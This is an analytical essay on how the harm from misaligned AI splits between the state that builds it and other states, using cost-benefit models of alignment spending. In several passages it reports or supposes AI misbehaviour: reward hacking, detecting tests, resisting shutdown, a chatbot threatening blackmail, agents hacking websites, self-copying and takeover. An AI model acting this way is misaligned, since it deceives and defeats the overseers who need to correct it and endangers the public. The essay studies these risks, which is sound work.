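# The costs of AI misalignment to the state that builds it and to everyone else

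## What a state loses by its own misaligned AI, and what others lose

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its builder did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing this. Misalignment matters to governments because armies, firms and ministries are likely to hand more and more of their work to AI, and because many people in Washington believe that the United States is racing China to build the most capable systems. If a state's AI goes wrong, some of the harm falls on that state and some on everyone else. A state may pay for alignment unprompted if it stands to lose heavily by its own AI, but if most of the damage would fall on foreigners, it may need treaties or outside pressure before it does.

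"Builder" means the state that develops and deploys the AI, together with the companies it directs or relies on. We treat that state as a single decision-maker weighing its own expected losses, because otherwise there is no clear way to ask what self-interest recommends. No real government works like this, and the simplification will cause problems when we consider future citizens.

### Misalignment and the cost of preventing it

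The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned system as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. For instance, an early version of one leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail, hacking and ruin, though nobody had intended it to. It is still unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

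In assessing what a state loses by its own misaligned AI, an AI counts as aligned if it does what its builder intends. If a government orders a fleet of AI-guided drones across a border and they go, the fleet is aligned in this sense however much damage it does, and the damage belongs in an account of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also separates two dangers: a state that loses control of its AI endangers all other states, and a state that succeeds in controlling a highly capable AI threatens its rivals' survival. These dangers may feel much the same to other states, but they differ greatly for the builder, which has an asset if it controls the AI and may be destroyed if it loses control.

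*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways a builder could end up with a system whose goals it did not choose. First, the designers may specify the wrong objective. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it. Second, the reward may produce the right behaviour for an unknown reason. Many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so a system that behaved well there may behave quite differently in use. Testing helps less than one would hope, because the most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested. None of this requires malice. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about an AI whose pursuit of its goals harms people as a by-product, for example by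 using up resources they need.

Misalignment is narrower than "loss of control", though writers often use the terms interchangeably. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can lose control of AI in many ways besides misalignment. The paper discusses a proposal to grade a loss of control by its severity and persistence. Persistence is especially useful here because it separates a takeover from a limited accident. In a takeover, misaligned AI gains lasting control over human institutions in one state or worldwide. A limited accident is a harmful failure that people survive, contain and can learn from.

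*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a company gives up to make its AI safer: money for data collection, testing and research; time; performance, as with a speed limit on self-driving cars; revenue from products it decides not to build; and perhaps the advantage of being first to market. A state gives up much the same things, and its alignment cost is the money, delay or lost performance it accepts to make its AI safer. Rendall and colleagues say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, is faster and easier to build without regard for safety than to build safely.

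Of the losses a state accepts to align its AI, those from delay probably vary most with circumstances. A state with no close rival may lose little by waiting six months. In a close race, the same delay may lose it the winner's advantage, which is how much better off a state is if it, and not its rival, builds advanced AI first and safely. Askell and colleagues caution that being first is not always worth much, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. Where that holds, a state gives up less by taking time for alignment than it might seem.

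### Externalities, for a company and for a state

In economics, a negative externality is a harm to people outside a transaction that the party causing it does not have to pay for. Askell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. If the brakes fail and the driver is hurt, the company can expect complaints from its customers. Harm to a pedestrian hit by the car is an externality, because she was never a customer. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harms unless courts or regulators make them pay for the damage. When a company does have to pay, economists say it "internalizes" the cost.

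Much of the harm that an AI company does to others falls on citizens of its own state, so a government that looks after its citizens has reason to care about harm that the company doesn't bear. Askell and colleagues note, for example, that when a flawed algorithm misjudges people accused of crimes, the harm falls on the accused and hardly at all on whoever bought the tool. Yet the buyer and the accused usually live in the same country. In a May 2025 comment on the forum essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, Carl Shulman wrote that the American and Chinese governments also have the power to stop their own companies from recklessly building an AI that overthrows the government, provided they believe in the risk and want to prioritise stopping it.

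For a state, the external cost of its own misaligned AI is the harm that crosses its border. The usual remedies for external costs are unavailable there, because no regulator or court has the authority over governments that governments have over firms.

Askell and colleagues add a qualification in a footnote that matters even more for states than for companies. If a safety failure is wide enough to hurt the company or its customers along with the public, the company will not treat it as an externality, although it may still give it too little weight. A large AI failure would also hurt the state that built the system, so it makes more sense to separate that state's losses from everyone else's than to ask whether the failure as a whole is an externality.

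### What the builder loses

A state whose AI is misaligned could lose control of its armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues expect militaries to become so dependent on AI that removing it would endanger the country, since a force without it would be outmatched. If the systems then turn out to pursue something other than their orders, the government must choose between defences it cannot trust and inadequate ones, and a rival may be watching as it decides. If the government has given AI a part in launching nuclear weapons, a mistake could do very great harm.

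A state could lose control of its economy and infrastructure in a similar way. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once AI runs supply chains and essential services, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes ruinously expensive, as switching off the power grid would be today. An analysis by RAND, the American policy research organisation, considers futures in which AI incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains, information systems or labour markets. In such futures, a state's ability to absorb and recover from disruption may decide how well it functions, and even whether it survives.

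A state can also lose its government, meaning that the people in office no longer decide what happens. This could happen abruptly. Rendall and colleagues describe an AI that hacks critical systems or steals sensitive information to gain bargaining leverage, or persuades people to leave it running. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which covers the transfer of AI research to AI agents, reports early and much milder attempts, in which misaligned agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies. The concern there is a cycle in which each misaligned system helps build a more capable and equally misaligned successor.

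Finally, the builder may lose the lives of its own citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a scenario in which an AI takes over robots, has them release a mixture of biological weapons and then rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. They offer it as one simplified baseline among many. Even if the details are wrong, a state whose AI kills people on a large scale would almost certainly lose some of its own citizens.

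Dependence on AI could harm a state even without misalignment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that competition could lead people to transfer power to AI systems bit by bit even if every system did what its user wanted. But dependence also determines how much damage misalignment can do. The same faulty system does little damage in a ministry that uses it to draft letters and a great deal in one that can no longer work without it. A state also remains exposed after its first advanced system turns out well, since dangerous misalignment may appear only later, in more powerful systems.

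### What others lose

Other states can suffer all of these harms from an AI they did not build. An AI could copy itself through the internet as computer viruses do, and Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that spreads its copies across scattered data centres and steals money to fund its plans, as North Korea has done by hacking. Rendall and colleagues quote a stranger possibility from the researcher Lukas Gloor, in which an AI sends its source code and building instructions to foreign governments with little to lose and promises to help them achieve world domination. Even if an AI does not try to spread, the harm it causes can reach other states through shared markets and supply chains.

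*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the economists' term "non-excludable" to the risk of the most extreme catastrophes, because the danger reaches every actor, whoever builds the system first, and a state that wins through hasty development is not exempt. A country with no AI programme is in the same position.

Humanity as a whole could also lose its say over the future. Rendall and colleagues consider superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which might end the contest among states by ruling over all of them. The victims would include everyone not yet born. If they are counted, they may well outnumber all present victims, and most of them would not have been citizens of the state that built the AI.

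Harm to an ally counts as harm to others, even if the builder has sworn to defend it, because an ally is another state. But if the ally collapses, the builder may lose bases, trade and intelligence, and those losses count as the builder's own.

Losses involving foreign users should be divided the same way. If a hospital abroad runs the builder's AI and patients die, the deaths count as harm to others, while the builder's lost sales and damaged reputation count as harm to the builder. If the builder compensates the hospital, part of the loss shifts from others to the builder, but the total harm stays the same.

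Harm to the builder's own future citizens is harder to assign. Askell and colleagues class harm to future generations as an externality because people who do not yet exist cannot penalise a company. That seems right for a company. But a state outlives its governments, and its future citizens are its own people, so it is more natural to count their losses as the state's. A government with an election in two years may care little about them, and would then act on a figure below the state's true loss. Counting future citizens as outsiders instead would reduce the builder's share of the harm, even though the facts would be the same.

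### Three measures of the builder's part

Let *H_b* be the internalized cost, the harm from the builder's misaligned AI that falls on the builder itself. Let *H_o* be the externalized cost, the harm from the same AI that falls on other states and their people. Three quantities then describe the builder's situation, and they are easy to confuse.

- The size of the internalized cost is *H_b* itself, in whatever unit one likes, money included.
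- The internalized share is *q* = *H_b* / (*H_b* + *H_o*), the builder's part as a fraction of the total.
- The builder-specific cost is what a state loses if its own AI fails, minus what it would lose if a rival's AI failed in the same way.

If a country with 5% of the world's population builds an AI that kills everyone on Earth, *H_b* is as large as it can be, because the country loses everything. But *q* is just 5% if we count only people now alive and count them equally. The builder-specific cost is zero, because a rival's AI would have killed the same citizens. If the AI instead shuts down the builder's power grid for a week and does nothing else, *H_b* is modest and *q* is close to 100%. The builder-specific cost is nearly all of *H_b*, because a rival's AI failing in the same way would have blacked out the rival.

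"It would destroy us too", "most of the victims would be foreigners" and "we would be just as dead if they built it" can all be true of the same event. The first is about how much the state loses, the second about its share of the total loss, and the third about how much more it loses by being the builder. A good part of the disagreement over what states will do comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

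*H_b* also has a ceiling. Askell and colleagues observe that a company may give too little weight to extreme risks if its ability to pay caps what it can lose. A state can pay more, but it still can't lose more than everything it has. Once a failure is bad enough to destroy the builder, any further spread adds only to *H_o*, so the total grows while *H_b* stays fixed, and *q* falls. How far *q* falls depends on the kind of failure.

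### When self-interest pays for alignment

Suppose a safety measure lowers the probability of a harmful failure by some amount, the risk reduction. A state that counts only its own losses should adopt the measure when

risk reduction × *H_b* > alignment cost.

The world as a whole gains from the measure when

risk reduction × (*H_b* + *H_o*) > alignment cost.

The left side of each test is the loss the measure is expected to prevent. The tests differ only in whose loss counts. Since *H_o* cannot be negative, any measure that passes the builder's test also passes the world's test. The problem is measures that pass only the world's test.

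The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. Let *H_b* be 100 and *H_o* be 900, in arbitrary units, and suppose a measure cuts the probability of failure by 2 percentage points. The measure is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2 to the builder and 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 to the world. If it costs 1.5, the builder adopts it out of self-interest, even though the builder would bear only a tenth of the harm from failure. If it costs 5, the builder refuses it, even though it is worth four times that much to the world.

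Now let *H_b* be 9 and *H_o* be 1. Although the builder carries 90% of the harm, the same measure is worth only 0.18 to it, so it refuses to pay even 1.5.

| Illustration | *H_b* | *H_o* | *q* | Worth to the builder | Worth to the world | At a cost of 1.5 | At a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large harm, mostly to others | 100 | 900 | 10% | 2 | 20 | Builder adopts | Builder refuses |
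| Small harm, mostly to the builder | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.2 | Builder refuses | Builder refuses |

Whether the builder adopts a measure depends on *H_b*, the risk reduction and the cost, but not on the share *q*. The share determines the gap between what a measure is worth to the builder and what it is worth to the world, which is always 1/*q* times as much. With a share of 10%, measures costing between 2 and 20 are worth adopting for the world but not for the builder, while with a share of 90%, only those costing between 0.18 and 0.2 are. The builder's refusal in the second case is not a failure of incentives, because the measure costs more than it would save the whole world.

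Both tests depend on how much a given sum would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether current research on misalignment will suffice as systems become more capable. The size of the reduction can change a state's decision. In the first case above, the builder would pay 5 if the measure cut the risk by more than 5 points instead of 2. Governments also act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A state might face an enormous *H_b* and still refuse to spend anything because it puts the chance of failure near zero.

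The tests also hold the rival's conduct fixed. This is harmless for a state with no close competitor, but in a race, slowing down for safety may let the rival's AI arrive first, perhaps with the same flaw. The builder-specific loss then matters as well.

Three competing views of the state's incentives each rely on a different one of these quantities. Matthew Barnett, writing about AI companies in the same 2025 discussion as Shulman, argues that builders already have enough at stake to take the risk seriously, because extinction would kill them too. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* and the forum post *Stress Externalities More in AI Safety Pitches* argue instead that most of the harm falls on other people, including future generations, so a builder that counts only its own share of the harm will accept too much risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared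 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would hit all the racers equally does not affect when each one decides to deploy, so the prospect of it does not slow the race, however terrible it would be.

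## The view that the builder has enough at stake to pay for alignment

Some writers think *H_b*, the harm to the builder itself, is so large that a government that understood the risk would pay for alignment unprompted. On this view, if governments spend little today, it is because they don't understand how much they could lose.

### Why the builder is likely to suffer first

A state that builds advanced AI will usually be its first and heaviest user. The system runs in data centres on the state's territory, and the state's ministries, armed forces and companies hand work to it before most foreigners do. If the system turns out to have the wrong goals, it already has access to the state's networks and perhaps the trust of the state's officials, both of which it would have to acquire in other countries.

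A misaligned AI may also have a reason to act against its builder in particular. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a powerful AGI could learn that letting people turn it off or modify it is a poor way to achieve its goal. The engineers who retrain the system and the officials who can order its data centres to shut down are mostly in the builder's country.

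*Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) introduces a report by Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on giving. The report lists ways AI systems might gain power, such as steering voters towards politicians who are less willing to keep AI out of other positions of power, or siphoning money out of financial markets that use AI. Both would probably be easiest in a country that had already deployed the systems.

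If this is right, the builder-specific cost is well above zero. If a rival's AI failed in the same way, the failure would begin in the rival's ministries, and everyone else would have some warning. How much that warning helps depends on how fast the failure unfolds. If it takes months, other states can disconnect their systems while the builder is still struggling to regain control of its own. If the AI has copied itself abroad within a day, other states are scarcely better off than the builder. Exports also narrow the difference, because a foreign ministry that runs the same AI faces much the same danger as the builder's own.

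### Ignorance or externality

Matthew Barnett has argued most directly that builders already bear enough of the risk. In June 2024 he commented on the Founders Pledge report, which had compared AI companies to chemical companies that keep the profits while their river pollution harms society. Barnett replied that if AI poses an existential risk, its developers bear that risk along with everyone else, so it is unclear why a fully rational and informed developer would race dangerously. He thinks the main problem is that nobody can easily predict the long-term results of widespread AI use, so developers may act unwisely.

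The two diagnoses call for different policies. Barnett accepts that a tax on AI development, or regulation with a similar effect, could be the answer if AI does large harm to outsiders and its benefits to them do not outweigh that harm. If the problem is ignorance, the answer looks more like research into how AI will affect the world. In that case, a government might achieve more by carefully assessing the danger to itself than by signing a treaty.

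Barnett extended the argument in May 2025, in the comments on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. He argued that the main benefits of AI are also widely shared, because higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs would reach far beyond the company that built it first. He drew on a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in which a planner weighs faster growth against a one-time risk of extinction. On Barnett's reading, AI companies only appear to be racing. They all weigh this same tradeoff but choose different paces, because some expect less danger and others care more about growth.

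Barnett was writing about companies, but in one respect his argument suits governments better. A company's owners consider their own lives and their shares, whereas a government that looks after its citizens considers millions of lives. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes extinction risk as a market failure, because an individual who pays to reduce it gets no perceptible benefit. A government can overcome this problem by taxing everyone who benefits.

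The argument fits governments less well in another respect. Military superiority cannot spread across borders as higher incomes can, because one state has it only if another lacks it.

Jones's model also gives Barnett less support than it seems to. It has a single planner with no rivals, so it cannot show that several builders acting separately would settle on the same pace. Jones doubts that they would. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) refers to "huge externalities" in what AI companies do. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he calls their position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. In a race, each builder may count only the risk it adds to the risk its rivals already create.

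Ignorance of the risk also does more damage when there are several builders. Shulman and Thornley note that, other things equal, those who most underestimate the dangers of an AI are the most likely to deploy it. Even if ten governments' estimates of the risk are right on average, the government with the lowest estimate may still deploy.

### A cost-benefit test for the United States

Testing the claim that the builder has enough at stake requires a figure for "enough". Shulman and Thornley ask what the US government should spend on preventing catastrophes if it applies the cost-benefit test it already uses for transport and environmental rules. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Their main calculation leaves out deaths abroad, so it comes close to measuring national self-interest.

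Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the AI estimates are the most speculative.

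The measures they propose include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI alignment and governance. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support that reduction with a thought experiment rather than a calculation. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

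The benefit to Americans then follows in four steps:

- A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so a cut of 0.1 points in its probability lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
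- The benefit may come only at the end of the decade, so Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the test even with the cautious values they chose throughout. It also passes if the government cares only about Americans alive today, who would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion. With the values they consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

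AI accounts for very little of the total cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. On their cautious values, that sum would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. To refuse, a government would have to be very sceptical about either the danger or the research.

The $646 billion is not quite *H_b*, however, because it covers American deaths in a catastrophe of any origin. If a Chinese AI killed everyone, the figure would include the American dead, but American alignment research would have saved them only if the Chinese builders had used it. Self-interest also justifies only a limited amount of spending. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious values, it is too expensive for the United States alone but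 worthwhile for a group of nations that split the cost.

### Jones's estimate

Jones starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. In a survey that Jones cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10% for existential risk, depending on the wording of the question.

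US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 (1% of $10 million) to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but the payment protects the rest of the person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

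His model makes that allowance. A representative person divides income between consumption and safety for a period, ten years in the baseline. At the end of the period there is a single chance of extinction, which is smaller the more the person has spent. If extinction does not happen, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life. At the best level of spending,

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

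where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American, since $10 million is roughly 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, and the best share is a little under that.

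For the full solution, Jones assumes a risk of 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which only lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
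| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts, as large as today's population | 29.5 |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. A risk of 0.1% is low enough to make spending nothing the best policy even if every other value stays at the baseline.

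This partly supports Barnett. A government that puts the risk at 0.1% can rationally spend nothing, while one that puts it at 1% should spend more than most countries spend on defence, and nobody has evidence that could settle which is right. On the other hand, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, suggests that disagreements over the risk matter less. It finds that even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. But it assumes that the payment removes the danger entirely, whereas Jones estimates the value of a remedy that might not work.

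Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations and does not treat foreigners as a separate group. Chevalier (2025) observes in *Existential AI risk* that Jones also leaves open who would pay, and she suggests that each national government could spend on behalf of its own citizens. On that reading, Jones's figures estimate what a state should pay if it cares only about its own living citizens.

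The argument from self-interest is much stronger for the United States or China than for a small country that builds advanced AI, because in Jones's equations the risk depends on total spending on safety research, however many people contribute. Suppose the baseline describes the United States, and consider a country with the same income per head and a tenth of the population. Each of its citizens has just as much to lose, but a given share of its income buys a tenth as much safety research. The equations then imply that the country, acting alone, should spend nothing.

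### What a 1% risk is worth to the nation

For the United States as a whole, Jones's value of life gives a simple figure:

340 million people × $10 million × 1% = $34 trillion.

Eliminating a 1% risk that everyone in the country dies would be worth $34 trillion. That is somewhat more than the US produces in a year, since Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9% would be worth a tenth as much, $3.4 trillion, which is still far more than anyone has proposed to spend on alignment.

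If avoiding a 1% chance of the loss is worth $34 trillion, the same arithmetic puts the loss itself, *H_b*, at $3,400 trillion, or about 110 years of GDP. No country could pay this, even to escape certain destruction. The figure only makes sense for pricing small changes in risk, and 1% may not be small enough.

### Stretching the value of a life

Governments estimate the value of a life by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by observing how much extra pay workers require to take dangerous jobs. The change in risk is often around 1 in 10,000. Someone whose choices imply a value of $10 million would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size. For a risk of 1%, which is a hundred times larger, the same rate implies $100,000, which many people do not have. Each further dollar is also harder to give up, so willingness to pay probably rises more slowly than the risk.

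Jones allows for this. At his baseline, a simplified formula that ignores both this and the falling returns to safety spending gives 40% of GDP, while the full solution gives 15.8%. Even the lower figure is far more than any government spends on AI safety.

Willingness to pay may also be distorted when a risk is very small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth, discusses a conjecture by the American judge Richard Posner. He thinks willingness to pay to avoid a risk falls faster than the risk itself, until people might demand nothing for bearing a minuscule one. The article rejects his adjustment, arguing that a life is worth the same whatever the probability of losing it. That seems right as a moral claim, but a government that follows its citizens' actual preferences might adopt the adjustment.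 It would then put little value on a measure that cuts the risk by one in a million, even if it accepted the $34 trillion for a risk of 1%.

The death of a nation also differs from 340 million separate deaths. A worker who takes a dangerous job for extra pay expects her family and her country to go on without her. Wage data can't measure what she would pay to prevent everyone she knows from dying at once, and that amount may well exceed the sum of what each of them would pay to save only themselves. Shulman and Thornley make a milder point of this kind. Government bodies in the United States and Britain have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than on preventing accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley think the same should hold for deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

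### If a takeover kills nobody

Both of these estimates count deaths, while the argument that the builder suffers first is about losing control. An AI might take lasting control of a country and leave its people alive, perhaps even prosperous. A calculation based on deaths would then show no loss, even though the state had lost its sovereignty.

Suppose that one takeover in four would kill everyone in the country and the rest would kill nobody. A 1% risk of takeover is then a 0.25% risk of death, and avoiding it is worth $8.5 trillion instead of $34 trillion. At roughly that level of risk, optimal spending in Jones's baseline falls to zero. Shulman and Thornley do not address this difference between catastrophe and death when they use Ord's 10% for AI. His figure covers any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which need not kill 5 billion people.

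Barnett doubts that misaligned AI would be so violent. In his comments on the Founders Pledge report, he argues that trade, compromise and the courts are usually the rational way to get what one wants, for AI systems as for people. Most people want money and housing, and few steal to get them. But the law restrains people partly because the state can overpower any of them, and it might not be able to overpower a very capable AI. The hacking attempts in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also suggest that misaligned agents do not reliably stay within the law, although those incidents were mild. If Barnett is right, though, his own case about incentives is weaker, because fear of dying gives builders less reason to spend money on safety when a misaligned AI is less likely to kill them.

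Cost estimates based on deaths may also understate what leaders stand to lose. A president or party leader who loses power to an AI loses it completely, even if every citizen lives comfortably afterwards, and nobody seems to have put a figure on that loss. Rulers have often accepted great harm to themselves, and especially to others, to stay in power. This may be the most convincing form of the argument from self-interest, because it concerns the people who decide.

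### What governments actually pay

According to these estimates, states should spend far more than they do. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from AI at less than $100 million a year. That figure may be out of date, but in January 2026 Jones told Gilson that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Pandemics are a useful comparison because the loss to the United States is on record. According to Shulman and Thornley, more than 1.2 million Americans died of Covid-19, and one estimate puts the total cost to the country at $16 trillion. On that estimate, lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. In 2019 the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity, and funding to prevent pandemics has not increased much since. Congress dropped $2.7 billion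 for pandemic prevention when it shrank a large spending bill. Even though Americans had suffered the harm very recently, their government did not spend what its own interest seems to have required.

The contrast with the 4% of GDP that the country gave up during the pandemic suggests that people will pay much more to escape a danger they can see than to prevent one they can't. Jones notes that much of the lost output came from individuals limiting their own activity. People can stay home to avoid a virus, but they may have no equivalent once a misaligned AI controls the power grid. Most of the useful spending would therefore have to come beforehand, when governments are least inclined to pay.

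Part of the explanation is political. Shulman and Thornley observe that many people would benefit from a safer world but few have reason to work for one, because whoever does the work bears much of the burden and receives little of the benefit. Politicians who call for spending on unfamiliar dangers win little public favour. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration. In Jones's baseline, the danger arrives after ten years, by which time an American president who took office at the start would have left.

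Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required US agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that paid too little attention to the results. Shulman and Thornley take this as a reason to think their policy feasible, since it only extends a familiar procedure to a neglected subject. But the procedure governs regulation. Officials would probably treat a decision to put a new AI system into the armed forces as a defence matter, and they would not be obliged to value the lives at risk at $10 million each.

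### The price of delay

Both estimates also treat alignment as something a state buys with money. In Jones's model, safety spending only reduces consumption. It doesn't lower income or benefit a rival. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion would go mostly to research, which a government could fund without delaying its own AI.

The need to wait may be a bigger obstacle for a state than the expense of alignment research. Shulman and Thornley say that guarding against misaligned AGI probably requires cautious deployment, with time for proper engineering and testing, and that nations in a race may cut corners. Neither calculation includes the winner's advantage that a state may lose by waiting, so a government could accept every figure in both studies, pay for the research and still refuse to wait. In the discussion of *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Shulman similarly wrote that governments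 would need to be far more convinced of the danger to hold back in the face of foreign competition than to rein in their own companies without such competition.

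## The view that most of the harm falls on others

The government that builds an AI chooses how much risk to run, but most of the people who would suffer have no part in the choice. Even if it paid for every safety measure that was worth the money to protect itself, it could still run more risk than the rest of the world would accept. Writers who stress externalities think this extra risk is a large part of the danger.

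### Why companies spend too little on safety

The economic argument was first made about companies. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make a company pay for some of the harm it does. Askell and colleagues argue that these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that a court would struggle to hold any one company responsible. Regulators have trouble measuring the risk, and a company that dislikes its country's rules can usually move.

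Microsoft, for instance, has warned that facial recognition could help people invade privacy or suppress political speech. A company may want to build in safeguards, but if it isn't liable for the abuse, they may cost more than they bring in. Microsoft therefore asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards.

Competition widens the gap, because a company that spends less on safety can move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut their own spending. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

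Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build a model of a race in which developers do not fully internalize the risk of misalignment. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner receives a prize worth 1. If there is a disaster, nobody receives the prize and every developer pays a disaster cost of its own. In the main version, a developer's expected payoff is

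chance of no disaster × its chance of winning − chance of disaster × its own disaster cost − what it spends on computing power.

Each developer's payoff leaves out the other developers' losses, so no developer spends anything to prevent them. If the developers are identical, each counts only its own part of their joint loss, which is half when there are two developers and a fifth when there are five. No developer's payoff includes the losses of people outside the race, so the share of the total harm that each developer counts is even smaller.

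A more hopeful result of the model is that the probability of disaster falls as close to zero as one likes if a single developer gets computing power cheaply enough and has something to lose in a disaster. The developer can then win comfortably while putting a great deal of effort into safety, and because safety costs so little, the prospect of even a small loss of its own is enough to make it do so. A modest subsidy, however, may make a disaster more likely. The result also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A state that keeps gaining power from better AI after it has beaten its rivals might never turn its attention to safety.

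### What carries over to states

The core of the argument applies to states almost unchanged, with foreigners in place of non-customers. Governments may even make the problem worse. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate AI too lightly in order to outcompete their rivals, so governments have a motive not to correct companies when they should.

The argument weakens a little, though, because governments are responsible for their own citizens and care somewhat about foreigners. They send disaster relief and sometimes accept losses to protect an ally. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, but they call this a worst case and do not believe it. They also warn that such assumptions can be self-fulfilling, and this applies equally to assuming that states are purely selfish.

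Because there are about 23 foreigners for every American, even a little concern for foreigners would make the US government count a much larger loss from AI misalignment. If it valued a foreign life at a twenty-third of an American one, it would count twice as much loss as if it counted only American lives. It is hard to know whether any government values foreign lives that highly when it decides on military technology.

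### The builder's share of a worldwide catastrophe

If a misaligned AI killed everyone, the simplest estimate of the builder's share of the harm, *q*, would be its share of the world's population. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects about 8.2 billion people for 2025, of whom 347 million live in the United States and 1.42 billion in China. On this estimate, *q* is about 4% for the United States and 17% for China.

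By economic output, however, the United States accounts for about 26% of the world total and China 17%. These shares are calculated from International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* reports IMF projections of $31.8 trillion for US output in 2026 and about $20.7 trillion for Chinese output. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* gives a world total of $123.6 trillion from the IMF's October 2025 data.

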